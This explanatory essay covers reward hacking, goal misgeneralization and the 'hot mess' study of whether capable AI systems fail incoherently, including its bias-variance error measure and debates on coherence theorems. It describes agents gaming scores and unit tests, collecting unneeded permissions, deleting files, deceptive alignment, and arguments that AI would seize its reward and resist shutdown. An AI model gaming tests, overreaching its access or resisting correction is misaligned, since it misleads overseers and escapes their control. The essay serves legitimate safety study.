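# Reward hacking and misspecified goals when capable AI systems also fail incoherently

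## Wrong objectives, unintended goals and inconsistent failures

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers chose, but in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. In a case from 2016 that researchers still cite, OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each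 pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the game and acts, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does is its policy; in modern systems a neural network computes it. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe this as a search through the space of possible policies for one that maximizes the reward the system can expect in future. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest value of

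$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs of the policy. Nothing in the formula refers to a race. If circling in the lagoon yields a larger sum than finishing the course, then circling is the better policy by the only standard that training applies.

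The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve, here winning the race. The proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that training or testing scores, here the points. Goal misspecification is a gap between the two, and reward hacking is behavior that exploits the gap. OpenAI attributed the problem to using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" where designers cannot easily capture exactly what they want. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the case as one of a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to make a task easier to learn, but in OpenAI's own account the targets were part of the game's own scoring. OpenAI therefore had not written the proxy itself, and the case shows that an existing measure can mislead as badly as one designed for the purpose.

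This is also called "specification gaming", and by 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. To close that loophole, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Even for a task a small child understands, it is easy to leave out one of these conditions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which opens with the same boat example, treats the idea mathematically.

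### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The designers wanted it to get the coin, so the reward was not misspecified like the one that sent the boat into the lagoon. In the training levels, however, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging enemies as competently as before.

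The correct reward did not prevent this because pursuing either goal earned the same reward in training. Let $R$ be the reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a hypothetical reward for reaching the right-hand end. The two are equal on the training levels, and training selects policies only by their scores on those levels, so something else must determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues point to the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Running right appears to be easier to learn.

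The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or merely moving right. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, the agent went straight through. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, at least in this video game.

Crude scores can make such a failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training and found that the agent still got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline program that only moved right, with random jumps and drops, got it 55.50 percent of the time, because the coin often lies in the way.

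This failure is called goal misgeneralization. A system learns an unintended goal that fits the training situations but produces unintended behavior in new ones. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. In their sense, a system has a goal if its behavior amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires anything. The effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer first asks the user for the missing values. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?"

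The main example shows why it matters whether an agent pursues the wrong goal or just breaks down. An agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order, with the help of an expert bot it could follow. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent that followed the wrong bot kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, and it did much worse than if it had done nothing or acted at random, which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

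Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can look alike, since in both a competent system does something its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues note that the training reward during the failure distinguishes them: the boat scores high, while the CoinRun agent scores low when it runs past its coin. The distinction also depends on how broadly one defines "specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, and under that definition a coin that never moves is itself a specification error. If misspecification means only a gap between the proxy objective and the intended goal, the two faults remain separate and have different fixes, a new reward for the boat and new levels for the CoinRun agent.

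### Optimizers, perfect and otherwise

Both agents so far have been good at something, and much of AI safety theory concerns extremely capable systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. Similarly, training always optimizes a neural network for something, but the network itself may not optimize for anything, or may optimize for something else.

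That definition requires a look inside the system, but most of the evidence on how AI systems fail comes from watching what they do. For this evidence, it is enough to call a system an optimizer if its actions reliably move the world toward a high score on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so the label is informative only if some objective explains the behavior better than a bare description would. Langosco and colleagues tested for this by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a rule with no aim. In a small grid world, their method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to a policy being goal-directed when it walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 when it had memorized one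 route and got stuck if it started from somewhere else. They concede that the method quickly becomes unworkable in large environments.

A perfect optimizer never deviates from its objective through confusion, distraction or noise. It is a limiting case that nobody has built, but theorists study it because they can work out its behavior from its objective. In 2019, for example, Hubinger and colleagues described research on corrigibility, the property of tolerating or assisting correction by one's programmers, as a search for a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that would lead a rational agent maximizing it to let people correct it. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that an agent maximizing its reward over the whole future would do best, if it could, to seize the mechanism that delivers the reward and make sure that nobody switched it off. According to such arguments, systems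 that maximize thoroughly would be very dangerous. It is much less clear how far the arguments apply to a system that maximizes only occasionally or loses track of its objective partway through a task.

### Three ways for a coding agent to fail

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can read the company's code, edit files and run commands, to fix a bug in its billing software. In training, the developer scored the agent's work with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. (SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports, scores agents the same way.) The intended goal is software that works, and the proxy objective is passing the tests.

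The agent may game the tests by leaving the faulty calculation alone and adding code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. All the tests then pass, but customers still get wrong bills. This is the same failure as in the lagoon example. Training rewarded this behavior, or would have if the agent had discovered it, so learning the proxy objective more thoroughly would not fix it.

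The agent may instead pursue an untrained goal, one that training never rewarded as such. Suppose agents with wider access to a computer system solved more tasks in training, and this one acquired a general tendency to collect passwords and permissions. It may repair the billing software well but also gather access that the job does not require. Langosco and colleagues produced a toy version of this in a maze with keys and chests. They rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Misgeneralization is one route to an untrained goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system with its own objective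 works out what training rewards and performs well in order to further that objective.

In the third case, the agent loses track of the task after forty commands, starts tidying an unrelated folder and deletes a file that the payroll system needs. The deletion serves no identifiable objective. On another attempt at the same task, the agent might repair the fault or break something else.

Repeating the task is therefore one way to investigate. The part of a system's error that repeats across attempts is called bias, and the part that changes from attempt to attempt is called variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every error repeats, to 1, when none does. A low value does not show that the system is coherent in the ordinary sense of acting over time as if toward one consistent set of goals. For example, a program that crashes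 at the same line every time has an error-incoherence of 0 but isn't pursuing any goal.

Seen from outside, a single act may fit more than one of these descriptions. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, writes that on difficult tasks AI systems sometimes use access keys they should not, delete files or violate security boundaries to succeed. The payroll file might be missing because the agent was confused, or because the agent removed it to make a test pass.

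Which of the three failures is most common affects what safety researchers should work on. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found mostly inconsistent errors on long tasks, and concluded that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes more important relative to "aligning and constraining a perfect optimizer". To support that conclusion, researchers would also need to show that gaming the proxy objective remains the open problem when capable agents often wander, and to settle whether unintended goals stop being a concern or remain a rarer but worse danger. Counting failures is not enough to decide this, because the agent that faithfully followed the wrong bot lowered its score more than the one that got stuck.

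There are four competing views of how capable AI systems fail. The first, held by Hägele and colleagues and by Sohl-Dickstein in an earlier essay (2023), is that more intelligent systems are not necessarily more coherent, and that the consistent errors most worth worrying about are those caused by badly chosen training objectives. The second is that systems become more coherent as they become more capable, so the central danger is still that they will steadily pursue an unintended goal. The third is Greenblatt's view that training produces what he calls apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work look successful at the expense of actually succeeding. The fourth is that gamed tests and erratic agents are ordinary engineering faults, which should be handled with the usual methods for making unreliable systems safe to use.

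## The view that inconsistent failures leave misspecified goals as the main problem

The study by Hägele and colleagues grew out of the 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher who later co-authored the study. He questioned one step in a common argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to that argument, developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest people, and then far more intelligent machines that are extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal they have. If that goal differs even slightly from what people value, the argument goes, the result will be disastrous, because seizing power and resources helps achieve almost any goal.

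Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the argument requires both intelligence and what he called supercoherence, meaning behavior much more coherent than that of any person or human institution. He doubted that supercoherence comes automatically with intelligence, since people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their objectives and sabotage their own plans. When the language models of the time did something unexpected, he wrote, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Their behavior was badly thought out and depended on details such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. He therefore proposed the opposite hypothesis, that greater intelligence tends to go with less coherent behavior, and called it the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

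### Ranking sixty entities

Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence or coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions. He recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then ranked all the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranking coherence were asked to consider, among other things, how well one could explain the entity's behavior "as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function". Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis, and each person started from a randomly ordered list.

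One group judged the intelligence of living creatures, organizations and machine learning models, and the other group judged their coherence. Within each category, the entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. The models were judged far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence, perhaps because evolution preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it.

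This is weak evidence about AI, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged, calling it a pilot experiment. The rankers agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken behavior they did not understand for disorder. He suggested that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

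Even if the theory is right, a more capable but less coherent agent may still be better at achieving its goals. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 percent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 percent has an effective capability of 30. He also says it should cause alarm if intelligence and coherence start to rise together.

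An incoherent system would give developers more warning than a supercoherent one with a subtly wrong goal. It would misbehave visibly at every stage of development, whereas the supercoherent system might cooperate until the difference between its goal and human interests became relevant. In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated the hot mess theory in terms of bias and variance. On the usual account, a superintelligent system's unwanted behavior will come mostly from bias, because the system is reliably pursuing another goal. The hot mess theory predicts that it will come mostly from variance. Researchers can test this version without relying on anyone's opinion if the task has a known right answer.

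### Error as bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues presented such a test at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Suppose a model attempts the same task many times. Let $y$ be the correct result, $f$ the result of one attempt and $\bar f$ the average result over all attempts. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f)^2\right]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(y-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\bar f)^2\right]}_{\text{variance}},$$

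where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a set of questions $q_i$, the researchers add up the variances and the errors first:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

The researchers originally called this just "incoherence." RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense, and someone on the researchers' side then promised a revision.

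Statistics textbooks usually use this formula to measure how much models would disagree if one were retrained many times with different data or a different random seed. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and repeat the task. The attempts differ because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. In the multiple-choice tests of knowledge, they also varied the worked examples that they put before each question. Their measure therefore shows how consistently one model repeats its mistakes, but not whether a second training run would have produced a model with different habits.

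On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, the researchers scored each unit test 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose one test passes in 24 of 30 attempts. The average result is 0.8 and the correct one is 1, so the squared bias is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and the total error is 0.20, so the error-incoherence is $0.16/0.20 = 0.8$. For a single test with pass rate $p$ below 1, the error-incoherence always equals $p$, since $p(1-p)/(1-p) = p$.

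Two agents with the same score can also differ in error-incoherence. Suppose a task has two tests, and both agents pass half of them on average. One agent always passes the first test and always fails the second, so all its errors repeat and its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

For multiple-choice questions, the result is a set of probabilities over the possible answers, and the main measure replaces squared distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

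$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right].$$

Here $y$ puts all its probability on the right answer, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy error, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The average $\bar f$ is a geometric mean, rescaled so its probabilities add up to 1. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. Hägele and colleagues also tried squared differences between probabilities and a count of wrong answers, and found qualitatively similar behavior.

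### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

The researchers did the work in summer 2025, so the models are more than a year old. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). All are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

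Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question on four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science. Each question came with 10 different sets of worked examples, and the model answered three times with each set.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from which they took 100 questions per subject, 5,700 in all.
- The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The agents had a bare command line and could exchange at most 250 messages in an hour.
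- Questions about safety, such as how a model would react to being shut down or having its objectives changed. These come from a collection called Model-Written Evals, although the researchers used the part that people had written.

To check whether 30 attempts were enough, they ran o3-mini 100 times on GPQA. The averages over all questions settled after around 30 attempts, but the estimates for single questions did not necessarily settle.

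The researchers then sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, or by the number of actions on SWE-bench, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length across the models and kinds of task. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On GPQA, the level of error-incoherence and its rise with length were nearly the same for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

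The safety results are less uniform. In the multiple-choice version, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on questions about a model's survival instinct, for example, but the published overview leaves out question sets without a noticeable trend. The researchers also let the models reply freely, without answer options. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how widely the replies to each question were spread around their average. With few exceptions, the spread grew with reasoning length. Free replies have no single correct embedding, so the researchers could measure variance but not its share of the error. In the published example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. The researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest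 in the data.

Difficulty could explain much of this pattern. Models reason longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong, so sorting by length may only show that mistakes on hard questions are more scattered. Hägele and colleagues accept that sorting by length also selects for difficulty. They considered whether the models were just guessing because the format forced them to pick one answer, but the pattern remained when they let the models give a probability for each option instead.

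A second comparison is better evidence than the first because it holds the question fixed. For each GPQA question, the researchers separated attempts with reasoning longer than that question's median from those with shorter reasoning, and they did the same on SWE-bench using the number of actions. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both groups. This does not establish that length causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong, or, as *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers.

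Letting a model reason for longer has a different effect from the model happening to reason for longer. Developers let customers set a reasoning budget, which roughly controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So more thinking does not in itself make errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct itself. As a rough check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, which can mark such a correction. They found no clear relation between this count and error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count went with higher error-incoherence.

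### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The 2023 essay was about intelligence rather than length of reasoning, so comparing models of different sizes on the same questions tests it more directly. Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU and grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions. It stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that trend noisy.

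The explanation lies in how quickly the two parts of the error shrink. Suppose that squared bias falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-a}$ and variance as $N^{-b}$. Then

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{1}{1 + cN^{-(a-b)}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If bias falls faster than variance, so that $a > b$, this share approaches 1 as the model grows, even though the total error approaches 0. In the experiment, bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. A larger model with higher error-incoherence can therefore still be more reliable than a smaller one. It makes fewer mistakes, and fewer of those that remain are repeats.

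The trend on hard MMLU questions also appeared in the Gemma 3 models but not in Llama 3. Across the Qwen3 tests, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. RobertM considers the results on size "mixed at best", and the researchers themselves describe the relationship as "inconsistent" in their summary. Sohl-Dickstein had originally proposed that more intelligent agents are less coherent. The later study, which also reprints his survey, makes the considerably weaker claim that smarter models are not consistently more coherent.

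### Training a model to imitate an optimizer

Exam questions say little about whether a model first learns what to aim for or first learns to pursue an aim reliably. Hägele and colleagues built a small experiment to separate the two. They took the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b),$$

which describes a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ sets its shape, and the researchers made the bowl 50 times as curved in its steepest direction as in its flattest. A conventional program walked downhill from 20,000 starting points, taking 4,096 short steps of equal length each time. The researchers wrote the positions and steps out as strings of digits. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next step from the current position. These networks were tiny, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

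In the test, each network started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps on its own, with each step starting where the last one ended. Error-incoherence rose as the steps went on for networks of all sizes. The smallest networks soon lost the path and stalled, which limited how much their results could vary. Larger networks followed the path for longer and ended nearer the bottom. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they became reliable at pursuing it.

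The variance in this experiment measures how much the final positions differed between starting points, not between repeated attempts from the same point. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so a second attempt from the same point would have followed the same path. The training data also contained only correct steps toward the correct target. The experiment is therefore a fair test of which skill came first in small networks with good training data, but it cannot show which would come first in a large language model whose training rewards something slightly wrong.

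### Why a language model might not become an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues did not investigate why error-incoherence rises, but they offer a general argument for expecting it to. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines, perhaps with some randomness, what state comes next. A language model fits this description because its state includes the text so far, and each token it adds becomes part of the state that determines the next token. Nothing in this process requires successive states to get closer to a goal. The researchers therefore argue that before reinforcement learning, language models are dynamical systems but not optimizers. Developers have to train them both to act as optimizers and to follow human intentions. Nobody knows which of these properties will be more robust as models grow.

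The researchers believe that the first kind of training is very difficult. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. In their summary, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension of a space into ten intervals shows how that could happen. Two dimensions give 100 cells and ten dimensions give 10 billion, and the system's next step has to lead toward the goal in every cell.

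This does not show that training will fail to produce optimizers. Developers do not pick systems at random, and RobertM notes in his post that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero. Counting constraints can also exaggerate the difficulty, because one simple rule may satisfy all of them, as "go downhill" does in the bowl experiment. The argument still supports the more modest claim that developers should not expect a model to become a consistent optimizer without considerable effort.

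Sohl-Dickstein had already given two reasons why that effort might fall short even when training optimizes something. First, developers usually deploy a trained model in situations where its training objective no longer applies. Second, reinforcement learning often has no single fixed objective, because it uses data from earlier versions of the policy and adjusts several interacting networks at once.

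Hägele and colleagues also argue that variance accumulates over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. That is true, but bias accumulates as well. Suppose that every step adds the same systematic error $m$ and an independent random error with variance $s^2$. After $T$ steps, the squared bias is $T^2m^2$ and the variance is $Ts^2$, so the variance's share of the error is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + Tm^2},$$

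which falls as the task gets longer. For the share to rise, as it did in the experiments, the systematic error must be close to zero, the model must correct it better than it corrects random slips, or one slip must lead to larger ones. That last possibility is plausible for an agent that deletes a file and then has to work without it.

Averaging many attempts is one way to correct errors. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging eight answers reduces the variance to 0.0375 and error-incoherence to about 27 percent. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this method because it cannot,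 for example, restore a deleted database and try again. Even where averaging is possible, it reduces only the inconsistent part of the error, so combining several attempts by a coding agent that usually games its tests will not produce a real fix.

### The error that remains when models do what they were trained to do

So far bias has covered every repeated error, whatever its cause. To explain why badly chosen objectives matter so much, Hägele and colleagues divide it into two parts:

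$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first part, $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$, is the average difference between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. (The name comes from "mesa-optimizer", Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that is itself an optimizer.) The second, $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$, is the difference between that training objective and the one the designers intended, so it corresponds to goal misspecification. The boat that circled in the lagoon had a large $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$, because it did what its score rewarded. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had the right reward but behaved in a way that did not match it, so its $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ was large. $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ also includes cases where a model consistently pursues a goal it was not trained to pursue. When an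 agent wanders off and deletes the payroll file on one attempt in ten, its error is mostly variance.

As models become more capable, they should do what training rewards more accurately and more reliably, which would shrink both $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ and variance. Greater capability does not reduce $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$, because a model that learns a misspecified objective more accurately is still learning the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues therefore worry that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ will come to dominate the error where designers have specified the objective badly.

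The invented numbers below illustrate the effect. The more capable model has a tenth of the weaker model's $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ and much less variance, but both models have the same flawed objective.

| | Weaker model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Error, $(\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}})^2 + \text{variance}$ | 0.60 | 0.073 |
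| Share of error from $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}^2$ | 7% | 55% |
| Error-incoherence | 58% | 27% |

The total error falls by almost 90 percent, but $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}^2$ stays at 0.04 and its share of the error rises from 7 to 55 percent. (The rest of the squared bias comes from $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}^2$ and from the product of the two biases.) If $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ and variance disappeared, the remaining error of 0.04 would all come from the flawed objective.

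The two biases can also have opposite signs. If $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is −0.10 and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is 0.20, the total bias is 0.10 and its square is 0.01. If further training removed $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$, the model would match its training objective perfectly but serve its designers worse, because the squared bias would rise to 0.04.

In the table, error-incoherence falls as the model improves, but in the experiments it rose with the length of the reasoning and sometimes with model size. The two are compatible because the experiments used tasks with well-defined targets, for which Hägele and colleagues believe there was no meaningful misspecification. Their measurements therefore support the claim that capable models often fail inconsistently when the objective is sound. The claim that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ will dominate when the objective is misspecified comes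 from the algebra and from an assumption that the other terms will shrink toward zero.

How soon that would happen depends mainly on the variance, which shrinks slowly on hard questions, according to the study's evidence. In the weaker model above, variance would have to fall almost ninefold, from 0.35 to 0.04, just to equal $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}^2$. That would take a model about nine times as large if variance were inversely proportional to model size, or about 77 times as large if it were inversely proportional to the square root of size. In the meantime, an agent with a flawed objective could be both erratic and consistently wrong, and its random errors could hide the systematic one.

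On this view, capable systems will pursue goals they weren't trained for less often than the usual argument assumes, and will cause something more like industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down. But they warn that "coherent pursuit of poorly chosen goals that we trained for remains a problem."

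## The view that capability brings coherence

To finish a long and unfamiliar job, a system has to keep choosing actions that serve the same end, notice when a plan has failed and avoid undoing its own work. A system that gets distracted while running a reactor, for example, is not very good at running it. Critics of the hot mess theory argue that systems able to finish such jobs will pursue their goals steadily, including any goals that nobody trained into them. Untrained goals would then remain the main danger, even if weaker systems often blunder.

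One argument for this view is mathematical. An agent with inconsistent preferences makes choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and a highly capable agent supposedly would avoid such choices. Another argument is based on what developers reward.

### Paying to go in a circle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explains the mathematical argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The waiter is about to serve a mushroom slice, and the diner pays a penny to switch to pineapple. Before the pineapple slice arrives, the waiter offers two free swaps, first to onion and then back to mushroom, and the diner accepts both. The diner ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

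Every swap matched the diner's preferences, but together they make up a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. Here the diner could have refused every swap and kept the penny. The preferences cause the loss because no numerical scores $u$ can satisfy

$$u(\text{onion}) > u(\text{pineapple}) > u(\text{mushroom}) > u(\text{onion}).$$

Any consistent ranking of the three pizzas would have prevented it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a similar case in which a dean charges an academic for each swap between three job contracts. The academic pays $60 to get back to the first contract, and the dean can then start again. An agent that others can exploit in this way is called a money pump.

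The same reasoning applies to quantities. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. Her trades don't fit any single exchange rate, since she gave 4 apples for each orange and later traded oranges away for 2 and 3 apples.

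When outcomes are uncertain, the corresponding rule is to maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

If an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5, a coin flip between one orange and three plums has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75$. The agent should therefore trade an apple for the flip.

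Yudkowsky describes these examples as instances of a large family of "coherence theorems". He infers that if people cannot see any way in which a powerful AI is defeating itself, they may as well model it as having consistent preferences. He adds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and that the theorems do not determine what an agent values or show that it stores any utilities internally. Other writers go further and argue that such an agent would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

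### What the theorems leave out

Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2022 study of goal misgeneralization, objected that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Take any policy $\pi$, let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ the next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ earns the maximum at every step. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a utility function, and so does the agent that loses track of its task and deletes the payroll file. Even the diner might have wanted exactly that sequence of swaps. We can't tell whether an AI is trying to bring about anything in the world just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

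Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied that coherence arguments can make goal-directed behavior more likely without ruling out other behavior. A contributor to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, a 2024 discussion of the dispute, points out that one can always invent an objective that a system maximizes, but not every system gets as much money or energy as it could. The claim about coherence is therefore testable if there is some reason to expect an AI to care about these resources.

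The argument therefore holds only if the AI also cares mostly about outcomes. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will …* (2026) argues that an agent can also have preferences about its own actions and, in theory, compete as well as one without them. For example, a trading program that valued profit but refused to mislead clients would forgo some profits without being inconsistent.

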